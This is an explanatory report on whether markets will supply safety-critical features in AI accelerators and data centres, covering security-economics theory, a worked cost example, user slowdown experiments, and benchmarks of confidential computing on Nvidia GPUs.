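# Will markets deliver safety-critical features in AI hardware and infrastructure?

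## Which protections are at issue, and who benefits from them

Security economics is the study of how the incentives of people who build, buy and run computer systems affect the security of those systems. Even a technically easy protection can go unbuilt because the firm that could build it would earn nothing by doing so.

The same problem arises in AI hardware. Developers train and run AI models on *AI accelerators*, specialised chips such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Large data centres hold thousands of them. Engineers can build *safety-critical features* into these chips and the servers and buildings around them. These features are protections whose failure or absence can raise the risk of serious harm from AI. Customers pay for some of them, but others mainly protect people who will never buy a chip.

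### Sellers and buyers

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the accelerators that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The designers depend on a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator. Server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn assemble the parts into racks.

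Most of the racks go to cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter included $60.1 billion from such very large operators and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. AI laboratories often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Governments both buy and rent accelerators.

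Unlike a shopper choosing a home router, a firm that spends billions of dollars on accelerators can employ its own hardware security team and take its demands straight to the designer. The laboratories have less direct access because, as tenants, they have to make their requests through the cloud provider. Google and Amazon both design chips and run the data centres that use them.

### The protections

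*Confidential computing* uses hardware to keep data and code encrypted or isolated while in use, even from the machine's operator. It is paired with *remote attestation*, in which a chip provides a signed statement that lets a distant party check what hardware and software is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a security module on the device signs measurements of the loaded firmware with a private key, and the distant party checks the signature against the matching public key. A laboratory that rents accelerators can use both to protect its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from the cloud's staff or an intruder.

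*Memory error protection* guards against bits that flip from 0 to 1 or back. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits beside the data, so the hardware can find a flip and usually repair it. Attackers can also cause flips deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that it flips bits in neighbouring rows, which it isn't authorised to change. Accidental or deliberate flips could damage an AI model without anyone noticing.

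*Memory-safe processors* limit the damage from programming errors. In CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, each pointer (the address where a program looks for data) carries bounds that the processor enforces, so a bug cannot give access to memory outside them. Much of the software on AI servers is written in C and C++, which do not enforce such bounds, and an intruder who exploits a bug in that software may gain access to the models or take over the machines.

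*Location verification* checks whether a chip is where its export licence requires it to be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the delay gives an estimate of the distance between them. The risk is that smuggled accelerators reach armed forces or other groups that a government wants to keep from building advanced AI. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require such checks on exported chips.

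*Verifiable reporting of computing use* would give a regulator or treaty inspector signed evidence of how much computation a training run consumed, making it harder to develop a dangerous model in secret. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them weak against a determined cheat because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that a proper on-chip meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes leaving the chips unchanged and tapping the cluster's network traffic instead.

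*Tamper evidence* consists of seals, sensors and enclosures that show when somebody has opened or altered a device. Some designs also respond to tampering. The think tank IFP, for example, describes an enclosure that would wipe its secrets and disable the chip. Many of the other protections depend on this one, since a person who can extract a chip's private key can forge its location or its reports. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from another think tank, notes that makers of commercial security hardware do not typically design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to it. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong goal and would settle for reliable evidence of interference, as nuclear inspectors do.

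*Security against theft of model weights* combines measures such as encrypted links between chips, confidential computing, guarded buildings and limits on outgoing data. The research institute RAND grades such defences in five security levels. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research.

### Sorting them by who gains

For the question of what a market will supply, the engineering matters less than where the benefit falls.

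| Who gains | Protections | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, who can see the benefit | Confidential computing with remote attestation; correction of chance memory errors | Exposure of weights and data on rented machines; corrupted training runs |
| The buyer, who cannot see the benefit | Resistance to deliberate memory attacks; memory-safe processors; tamper evidence that guards the customer's own secrets | Sabotage of models; break-ins |
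| Outsiders | Security against weight theft, beyond what the laboratory's own losses justify | Criminals or hostile states using a stolen model |
| Outsiders, against the buyer's wishes | Location verification; verifiable reporting of computing use; tamper evidence that guards against the chip's owner | Smuggled chips; secret training of dangerous models |

Some of these placements are matters of judgement. A laboratory would lose a lot if a rival stole its weights, so it will pay for much of the security itself, and only the security beyond that belongs in the outsiders' category. Tamper evidence appears twice because the attacker differs. Chip security has traditionally protected the user's secrets from other people, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, but a chip that reports on its user has to treat that user as a possible attacker. Some owners will not object to location checks. The same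 workshop report argues that an owner could use them to show cheaply that no chips have gone missing, and that governments confident in the checks might apply export controls to fewer countries.

Still, most requests for the features in the last row come from people who are not customers. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reporting of computing use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which favours such features, proposes that governments create demand by writing them into export rules and data-centre security standards. Governments would have little need to do this if buyers were already asking for the features.

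### Externality, information asymmetry and moral hazard

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the sale. In October 2016, teenage hackers used the Mirai malware to take over hundreds of thousands of webcams and similar devices and disrupt large parts of the internet in North America. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) use this case in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* to show how weak security in cheap hardware can harm people who neither made nor bought it. The theft of model weights could likewise harm outsiders if the thief used the model to carry out cyberattacks.

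*Information asymmetry* exists when the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. The buyer of an accelerator can measure its speed in an afternoon, but has no comparable test of whether its security module would withstand a skilled attacker. Healey and colleagues write that even a chief information security officer has no easy way to tell whether a product is secure. Buyers therefore choose on price, and producers leave the protection out.

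*Moral hazard* is carelessness that arises because somebody else bears the loss. For example, if a cloud provider's contract makes the tenant bear the whole cost of stolen data, the provider has little reason to pay for tamper sensors in the racks it controls. The tenant can at least try to renegotiate the contract, which makes this different from an externality such as a cyberattack, where the victims have nobody to bargain with.

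### Where the field came from

The best-known early case of moral hazard in computer security involved cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. Ross Anderson concluded in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. Other differences between the countries' banks may have contributed, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that security is mainly a matter of spending more.

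Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that perverse incentives were at least as much to blame for poor computer security as inadequate access controls, cryptography and testing. He cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

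In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) describes a dispute from around 2002 over a security chip that Microsoft, Intel and others proposed to fit in personal computers. The chip would monitor start-up and store keys. Anderson argued that the scheme looked better suited to locking customers into Windows and Office than to reducing infections. A security feature can therefore serve the seller's own ends, and its presence in a product does not show that customers wanted it.

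A 2008 study by Anderson and others for the EU's network security agency recommended a law requiring firms to disclose security breaches, and the European Commission took up the idea. Measurement has lagged behind policy. Healey and colleagues describe the literature on market failure in cybersecurity as thin and mostly anecdotes and examples. They quote Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complaining of how little anyone knows about the gap between the risks a business has reason to reduce and those society needs it to reduce.

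### Market failure in AI safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international assessment of AI risk, uses the same reasoning. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries. It lists market failures among four kinds of obstacle to managing the risks of general-purpose AI. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Liability is also uncertain because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

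Bengio and colleagues write about models, so applying their argument to chips and data centres is an inference, though the problem has a similar structure. They also treat information asymmetry as a separate obstacle, by which they mainly mean that developers know things policymakers do not. Attestation for customers would do little to close that gap, but verifiable reporting of computing use would address part of it.

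*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), however, offers a theoretical argument that markets can reward safety. It models a provider that sells access to an AI model to businesses that bear safety-related costs of their own. These businesses prefer a safer model, so the provider can charge them more for it, and competition among the businesses generally raises investment in safety. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, so its conclusion applies where the paying customer bears the harm.

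IFP's essay reports demand for verification among AI developers, data centres and their customers, but considers market participants unlikely to build it on their own, since no firm combines the skills, resources and incentives. IFP asks for a public research programme of about $30 million over three years. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in roughly that much every forty minutes, so the price of the research can hardly be what holds the industry back. A more likely obstacle is the cost of changing the product, because tighter security on the chip itself may mean delaying or replacing the whole AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that this runs against commercial incentives.

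## How a vendor decides whether to build a feature

A vendor thinking of adding a protection to an accelerator compares what it would cost with what it would bring in. Part of the cost is fixed, because engineers have to design the circuits, write the firmware and test both whether the vendor sells a thousand chips or ten million. The rest grows with every chip, because extra circuits use power and take up silicon, so fewer chips fit on a wafer. Many protections also slow the chip down. Hastings (2023), in *The Economics of Hardware Security*, a thesis proposal at Columbia University, notes that defences against memory bugs generally either reduce running speed or take up chip area, and that lost area amounts to lost speed as well.

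Delay can cost more than any of these. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter reported in November 2026, or more than $8 billion a week. A week's delay that permanently lost only 3% of that week's sales would therefore cost about $250 million. Many customers would wait or buy the previous model, but a vendor can't count on that when rivals are about to launch.

The revenue from a safety feature depends on how many buyers value it, how much they would pay, and how the vendor sells it. The vendor can sell it as an option, which goes only to buyers who choose it, or as a *default-on feature*, which is fitted and active in every unit sold.

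### A worked example

In this invented example, a vendor expects to sell 5 million chips. Designing a protection would cost $200 million, and adding it would cost another $100 per chip, including the cost of area, power and lost speed. Buyers of 2% of the chips value the protection at $1,000 per chip, and the other buyers don't value it at all. Each protected chip would spare third parties an average of $150 in harm, for instance by making criminals less likely to steal a model from it.

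If the vendor offers the protection as a $1,000 option, it sells 100,000 units and earns $900 on each. The total, $90 million, is less than half the cost of the design, so the vendor doesn't build it.

If the vendor instead fitted the protection to every chip, it would spend $500 million on fitting and $200 million on design, and it could not raise the price without losing some of the customers who see no value in the feature. But outsiders would gain $750 million and the interested buyers $100 million, so society as a whole would be $150 million better off (750 + 100 − 500 − 200).

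| | Sold as an option | Fitted to every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Protected chips | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Value to buyers | $100m | $100m |
| Harm spared to outsiders | $15m | $750m |
| Cost of fitting | $10m | $500m |
| Cost of design | $200m | $200m |
| Vendor's result | −$110m | −$700m (price unchanged) |
| Society's result | −$95m | +$150m |

The option would also be a waste for society, so the vendor is right not to offer it. Society misses a gain on the other 4.9 million chips. Protecting each one would cost $100 and save outsiders $150, but its buyer has no reason to pay for that.

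Vendors do abandon security products when demand is too low, as Digital Equipment Corporation did in 1990 when it cancelled a high-security kernel for its VAX computers because it expected too few sales. Modest changes to the figures would make the option break even. About 4.4% of buyers would have to want it instead of 2%, or the vendor would have to be able to reuse the design in later generations of the chip. But more than 95% of the chips would still be unprotected. To profit from fitting the feature to every chip, the vendor would have to be able to raise the price of each one by at least $140 without losing sales, to cover $100 for fitting and $40 for that chip's share of the design.

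### The marginal buyer

Whether the vendor can raise its price depends on the *marginal buyer*, the customer who is just willing to buy at the current price. Customers who value the chip far above its price will buy it anyway. The economist Michael Spence worked out the implications for product quality in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975).

Suppose a vendor sells q units of quality s, each costing c(s) to make. The highest price at which it can sell them all is P(q, s), which is what the marginal buyer will pay. Its profit is

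q × [P(q, s) − c(s)]

and for any given q, profit is highest where

∂P(q, s)/∂s = c′(s).

The left side is what the marginal buyer would pay for slightly more quality, and the right side is what that extra quality costs per unit. A planner who cared about all the buyers would replace the left side with the average across all of them. Prices don't show how much the other buyers value quality, which Spence saw as the source of the market failure. This is also a problem for a regulator, who would need to know that average to correct the vendor's choice.

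Suppose that, in the example, a fifth of buyers valued the protection at $1,000 and the rest at nothing, and that the vendor had to fit it to all its chips or none. The average buyer would then value it at $200, against a cost of $140, so buyers as a group would gain $300 million from having it. But if the marginal buyers are among the four-fifths who don't care about it, raising the price drives them away, and the vendor may well leave the protection out. The vendor could solve this problem by selling the protection separately to the buyers who want it. Spence's result therefore matters most for protections that a vendor cannot easily sell separately, such as bounds checks built into the core of a processor.

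A vendor can also err by adding more protection than the average customer wants. This might happen if the marginal buyers are hospitals that hesitate to put patient records on rented accelerators.

In the base case, though, the average buyer values the protection at only $20. Even a vendor that perfectly served the average buyer would leave it out, because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't buyers.

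*Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Ellison, explains why a vendor with market power doesn't always supply too little quality. For a given number of sales, a monopolist often chooses too little quality because it considers only the marginal buyer. But it also charges more and sells less, so its remaining customers are those who value the product most, and they often want higher quality. This second effect can counteract the first. If all buyers are alike, the monopolist chooses the optimal quality.

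*Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets* (Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum, 2019) estimates that between 1997 and 2006 the quality of American cable packages was 23% to 55% higher than was socially optimal, and prices were 33% to 74% higher. It attributes the excess quality to competition from high-end satellite services, without which the cable companies would have degraded their packages. But customers can easily see which channels a package includes, so the result is little evidence of how companies compete over hidden protections.

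A vendor with a range of products has another reason to hold quality down. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) studies a monopolist that sells several versions of a product and cannot tell its buyers apart before the sale. It almost always gives buyers lower quality than they would get under competition, because a poor, cheap version keeps richer customers from trading down. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who argued in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs for this reason, not to save the few thousand francs a roof would cost.

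The same could happen with chips. The example assumes that the vendor saves the whole $100 on each chip sold without the protection. In practice, it might put the same circuits on every chip and disable them for customers who haven't paid for the protection. The vendor would then pay for the silicon either way, and turning the protection on would only use some power and slow the chip somewhat. The vendor might still leave it off to protect the price of its premium version.

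Accelerator sales also differ from the textbook case because a few cloud companies buy most of the chips and can negotiate separately. A company that wants a protection badly enough can offer to pay for the design. In the example, such an offer wouldn't help even if one company accounted for all the interested demand, because the protection would be worth $100 million to it and cost $210 million to supply.

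### Speed to market and lock-in

Delay is one of the costs of building a feature, and Anderson argued in 2001 that in many information technology markets it outweighs the others. A product often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and switching products is expensive for customers. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so entering early is very valuable. The attitude Anderson sums up as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" can then be rational.

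Early on, a platform vendor also has to win over the firms that write software for its platform, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Anderson attributes this weak security to Microsoft's race against rival platforms, and later rejected the idea that its engineers were simply careless.

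Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* that once a vendor has become dominant, it may add more security than its customers need, but design it to make it harder for them to leave. They also point out that a vendor may not know how secure its own product is, which gives it even less reason to invest in security.

Much of this applies to AI accelerators. A laboratory that has written its software for Nvidia's CUDA programming platform would have to rework a good deal of it to move to another company's chips, and a new entrant has good reason to avoid anything that makes programming harder. But leaving security until "version 3" does more harm in a chip than in a program, because a software company can send out a patch, while a flaw in the silicon may stay in data centres for years after the chip's successor goes on sale.

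### What users would accept for a slower machine

Buyers notice lost speed more easily than any other drawback of security. Hastings and co-workers ran what the proposal describes as the first known experiments to put a dollar value on that loss.

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the main experiment, each participant received one take-it-or-leave-it offer of up to $10 a day to run their own Windows 10 computer 10%, 20% or 30% slower for at least seven days. If they accepted, a program capped their processor's speed, so they had a reason to answer carefully. The researchers then estimated the payment at which a person became more likely than not to accept.

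In a second experiment, participants browsed the web, watched video and edited documents at both speeds, then said what lump sum they would want in return for a permanent slowdown. The researchers also put both questions to 306 people in an online survey, without slowing their computers.

| Slowdown | Daily payment, experiment | Daily payment, survey | Lump sum, experiment | Lump sum, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
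| 10% | $2.27 | $11.15 | $381 | $499 |
| 20% | $4.07 | $22.85 | $457 | $1,214 |
| 30% | $4.44 | $24.92 | $853 | $3,723 |

Hastings uses the daily figures to judge an imaginary patch that would save a user $1,000 a year in ransomware losses, or $2,000 over two years. If the patch slowed the machine by 30%, the lost speed would cost the user about $3,240 over those two years, more than the patch saved. If it slowed the machine by 10%, the lost speed would cost about $1,660, so the patch would be worth installing.

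People who had tried a slower machine asked for much less money to use one than people who had only imagined it, and all but one of those who accepted the daily payment continued to the end of the study. Hastings concludes that resistance to slower computers may be more psychological than practical, and that vendors may be able to give up more speed for security than they think. That seems plausible, but a vendor has to sell the machine before the buyer has used it, so exaggerated fears may still determine whether the buyer chooses it.

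The numbers are rough. The daily experiment had only 21 to 24 people at each level of slowdown, and the 95% range for a 10% slowdown runs from $1.54 to $3.02. The ranges for 20% and 30% slowdowns overlap heavily. The daily and lump-sum answers are hard to reconcile, since $381 equals less than six months of daily payments and most computers last much longer. Participants had to let a stranger's program run with administrator privileges, which many people refused to do, so the sample probably contains too few people who worry about security. The experiments measured how much money people wanted in return for losing speed and didn't test what they would pay for protection.

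### Why firms adopt secure hardware

The best evidence on business customers comes from interviews. *Drivers and barriers for secure hardware adoption across ecosystem stakeholders* (Tomlinson, Parkin and Shaikh, 2022) reports 23 interviews with 25 senior managers and technical staff between April and July 2021. Eleven of the participants worked in design and manufacturing. The others worked in systems integration, consulting and certification, or for organisations that represent or include end users. The participants discussed products such as chips that store cryptographic keys or check a machine's software as it starts.

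Every participant cited compliance, standards or regulation as a reason to adopt such hardware. One said that "unless it's compliance related, it's a nice to have". Another thought you could almost trace the sales of hardware security modules from the dates when new rules came in. Some firms also wanted to protect their designs, revenue or reputation, and one participant insisted that firms would still care without the rules. Another doubted that existing regulations were specific enough to favour hardware over software.

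The main obstacles were cost, complexity and a shortage of skills. In cars, the parts for a basic security module generally cost less than a dollar, according to an industry article that Tomlinson and colleagues cite, yet manufacturers still give cost as a reason to leave them out. Engineers also have to learn the module's programming interface and make it work with equipment from other suppliers. One participant said that many Arm chips already contain a protected area for sensitive code, but that developers barely use it.

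Participants also had trouble showing the benefits of spending on security. One said it was easy to count the processor cycles a product freed up, but normally hard to say how much safer it was. Another knew of no scientific way to estimate the cost of a breach before it happened. This makes it hard for a security team to justify the expense to managers who can see exactly what the alternative would save.

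Small orders caused problems too. A participant with experience of the military market described an order that seemed big to the buyer but was tiny compared with mobile phone volumes. Another remembered that Arm once licensed its secure technology only to customers who used millions of chips, which shut out anyone with a good idea and a small market. Like the 2% in the worked example, these buyers were willing to pay but were too few to interest the supplier.

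Most of the participants' experience came from the car and electronics industries, and many talked about what other firms did. Trade associations helped to recruit them, and a British programme connected with the adoption of secure hardware funded the study. These limitations don't undermine the finding about compliance, which came up across different kinds of firm, but that finding is weak evidence about how a cloud company chooses accelerators.

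### From home computers to data centres

Hastings warns that the experiments apply only to end users. Buyers of servers may need speed more, and may be better at judging security.

A data-centre operator can also price lost speed more exactly. If its accelerators run 10% slower, it needs about 11% more of them to do the same work. For a $30,000 accelerator, that costs roughly $3,300, plus the extra electricity and space. Even a 1% slowdown costs more than $300, or three times the total cost of fitting the protection in the worked example. If the operator cannot get more chips or electricity, the loss is larger because it has to turn away paying work.

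At $2.27 a day, home users wanted about $830 a year to accept a 10% slowdown, which may be close to the price of the whole computer. Relative to the cost of the hardware, that is more than a data-centre operator would normally need, so home users don't necessarily care less about speed. The dollar figures for one group therefore don't apply to the other, and multiplying the home users' figure by the number of chips in a data centre would be meaningless.

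The gap between imagined and experienced slowdowns probably also applies less to cloud companies, which can run their own software on a sample chip before ordering and so have less need to guess. They may also use lost speed to argue for a discount. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that could let a program read data it had no right to see. Tomlinson and colleagues cite work that puts the slowdown from the software fixes at up to 15% to 20%, and a Reuters report predicting that cloud companies would press Intel for lower prices. Cloud companies still installed the fixes, because the flaws could have exposed one customer's data to another. They might have been less willing to accept the slowdown if the fixes had protected only people outside the data centre.

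## Confidential computing, a protection that found paying customers

A cloud provider's administrators control the system software on the machines it rents out, so they can normally read anything in memory, including a hospital's patient records or an AI lab's model weights. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell confidential computing, which removes much of that access. The tenants who want this protection are paying customers, and they can keep their work off the cloud if they don't get it.

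### From the key in the chip to the signed report

Nvidia has published few details of how its version works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces the design together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

The GPU's protection also depends on the server's main processor, where the tenant first starts a confidential virtual machine using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one server can run many of them for different tenants. The processor encrypts the confidential machine's memory with a key that the cloud provider's software never holds.

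The GPU then has to join the virtual machine inside the protected area. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in each chip, and only a small security processor on the GPU can read it. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its main firmware before running it. It then agrees on a secret with the driver in the tenant's virtual machine, and both sides derive keys from that secret to encrypt the traffic between them. Anyone who taps the connection should get only encrypted data. Inside the GPU, the data must be unencrypted for the chip to work on them, so their protection there depends on access controls and the difficulty of reaching memory in the same package as the chip.

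A distant tenant still needs to know that the machine really has all this, which is the job of remote attestation:

1. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs the result with a key derived from the identity in its fuses. The main processor produces a similar report.
2. A verifier checks the signature by following a chain of certificates back to Nvidia.
3. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of known-good values.
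4. If everything matches, a key server releases the key that decrypts the model. Until then, the cloud holds the weights only in encrypted form.

Nvidia offers to check attestation reports through its own online service. In a July 2026 post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia engineers note that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay later requests. A valid report shows which firmware is running, but not whether that firmware has flaws.

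### How SGX left the PC and stayed in the server

Intel brought an earlier form of this technology, called SGX, to its consumer processors in 2015. SGX let a program keep code and data in an enclave, a private region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* points out that Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format, appeared in the same year. Films became the most visible use of SGX on home computers, where licensed player software relied on it to decode the discs without letting the PC's owner copy them. The owner could watch the film, but the copy protection served the studios, which hadn't bought the processor.

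Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors with the 11th generation, so PCs with these or newer chips cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, as Intel confirms on a support page. Brinkmann (2022) reported in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* that CyberLink, which makes a popular player, advised customers to stay on 7th to 10th generation processors and not to move to Windows 11.

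Anil Rao, then an Intel vice president, gave the company's brief explanation in a post titled *Rising to the Challenge*. On PCs, Intel was moving to security technologies that were designed for particular uses and that it had agreed on with its main partners in the PC industry. For Xeon server processors, Rao promised that SGX was "full steam ahead", and Intel also planned to add TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. By January 2022, Intel was referring server customers who wondered about the future of SGX to this post.

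Rao mentions neither weak demand nor security flaws. Researchers had found numerous vulnerabilities in SGX by then, as Hackaday notes, and these may have influenced the decision. But Intel kept SGX in servers despite them, so they can't be the whole explanation.

A more telling difference between the two markets is that server customers wanted enclaves for their own purposes, while no comparable group of PC owners seems to have. Rao's examples for servers are the insurer Swiss Re, the retailer Magnit and the contractor Leidos, as well as Microsoft, Alibaba, IBM and OVH, which sold cloud services protected by SGX. Many users wanted to combine their data with other organisations' data without revealing it. The University of California, San Francisco, for instance, used an SGX-based service to test AI algorithms for medical devices on several organisations' data, while hiding the patients' records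 and the developer's model. Rao's post is marketing, so it shows that such customers existed but not how much they spent.

### The move to AI accelerators

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. Nvidia already had some of the parts. It says it had been authenticating the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100, two generations earlier.

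At first the protection covered only one GPU at a time, which ruled out models too large for a single chip. Nvidia later extended it to systems with eight H100s or H200s. The Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between up to eight GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia presented in January 2026, covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Laboratories will pay more to protect weights that cost more to train, and VentureBeat makes the business case for this protection by citing Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

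Some customers handle other people's private data. Nvidia names Deepgram, whose voice recognition runs in regulated industries. The protection covers both Deepgram's model and its customers' recordings. Other customers mainly want to protect a model. Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing to install proprietary models in companies' own buildings.

In October 2026 Nvidia added a version for leading AI laboratories called Confidential Bare Metal. The laboratory rents an entire server from a cloud company and manages all the software on it, and the cloud company can't read the model. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a news report on the launch, lists Cohere as a developer that plans to use it and Google Cloud as a provider extending its support. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support Nvidia's confidential computing. A cloud company that buys this protection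 against its own staff can win tenants who would otherwise keep their work in-house.

Two very large buyers have also pushed for confidential computing. In May 2024 OpenAI publicly called for accelerators that could prove their identity cryptographically and keep model weights encrypted until the weights reached the chip. This request can't have created the feature, because Nvidia had already built a first version into the H100, but it showed vendors that one of the biggest users of accelerators wanted more of it.

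Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone, and at first ran it only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that combines Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple promises its users that nobody else can read their requests, and it couldn't have kept that promise on Google's machines without such hardware. According to Google Cloud (2026), Apple and Google worked closely with Intel and Nvidia to build the platform to meet Apple's goals. The individual parts were already on sale, but Apple says nobody had previously combined them into a complete service that could run worldwide. Apple used its influence as a large buyer to get several suppliers to make their products work together.

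### The cost in speed

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and instructions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the performance of one server with eight B200 GPUs when the protection was on and off. The GPUs calculated just as fast with it on, but each instruction from the main processor took 15.7 microseconds to send instead of 3.45, because it had to cross an encrypted channel.

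In a synthetic test with about 181 such instructions per step of text generation, the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the instructions so the processor could send them together, the protection lengthened each step by only 4%. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on software. Well-tuned systems lost 1% to 3% of their throughput, while a single GPU with a standard software package lost 35% to 39%. Even on a tuned system, a workload of short answers lost 14%.

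Overhead is harder to reduce in training because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links. Encrypting those exchanges added 10% to 13% overhead, which better software can't remove.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in showing that the performance loss is small, and Nvidia certainly does. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its test of a B300 system reached 98% in only two of fourteen settings. The median loss was 3.5%.

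Results vary more on the older H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that two models ran 15.0% and 17.5% slower than normal. The paper lists these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected speed. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found the largest losses, in tests that repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU's memory. Every swap sends a full set of weights through the encrypted connection.

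| Test | Who ran it | Chip and work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Phala Network, Fudan University, io.net | H100, typical queries | Under 7% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | University of Murcia, IBM | H100, frequent swapping of models | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mozilla | H100, steady queries | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential.ai | B200, queries, tuned software | 1–3% |
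| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential.ai | B200, queries, standard software, one GPU | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential.ai | B200, training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Nvidia | The vendor | B300, queries, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |

The low figures for the newer chips come from firms with products to sell, but they also reflect software fixes that the Mozilla team may not have had. An operator that loses 3% of its speed needs about $930 of extra capacity for every $30,000 accelerator, and at Mozilla's 17.7% gap it needs $5,300. Customers who turn on confidential computing at that price must value it highly.

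### How many customers switch it on

Neither Nvidia nor the big cloud companies appear to publish the share of customers who use confidential computing. Nvidia's descriptions suggest that it is still optional. The company tells customers to identify the workloads that need protection and then secure those "with a few keystrokes". Nvidia's staff profile *Vidhya Krishnan* says that Krishnan, a lead hardware architect for the feature, looks forward to it becoming the default mode of deployment.

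Nvidia builds the circuits for confidential computing into its current data-centre GPUs, but the protection is active only if someone turns it on. It reduces speed, so an operator whose tenants haven't asked for it has good reason to leave it off.

Using confidential computing on only some machines may benefit third parties much less than the share of machines covered suggests. A laboratory may keep copies of the same weights on many machines and several types of chip, and a thief needs only one copy. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, therefore argues that the security of the weights depends on the least secure chip and data centre in use. Protecting nine-tenths of the machines could leave the risk of theft almost unchanged if the thief can find the remaining tenth.

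### Public protection as a by-product

When a laboratory protects every copy of its model from rivals, the model also becomes harder for criminals and hostile states to steal, and outsiders benefit without paying for it.

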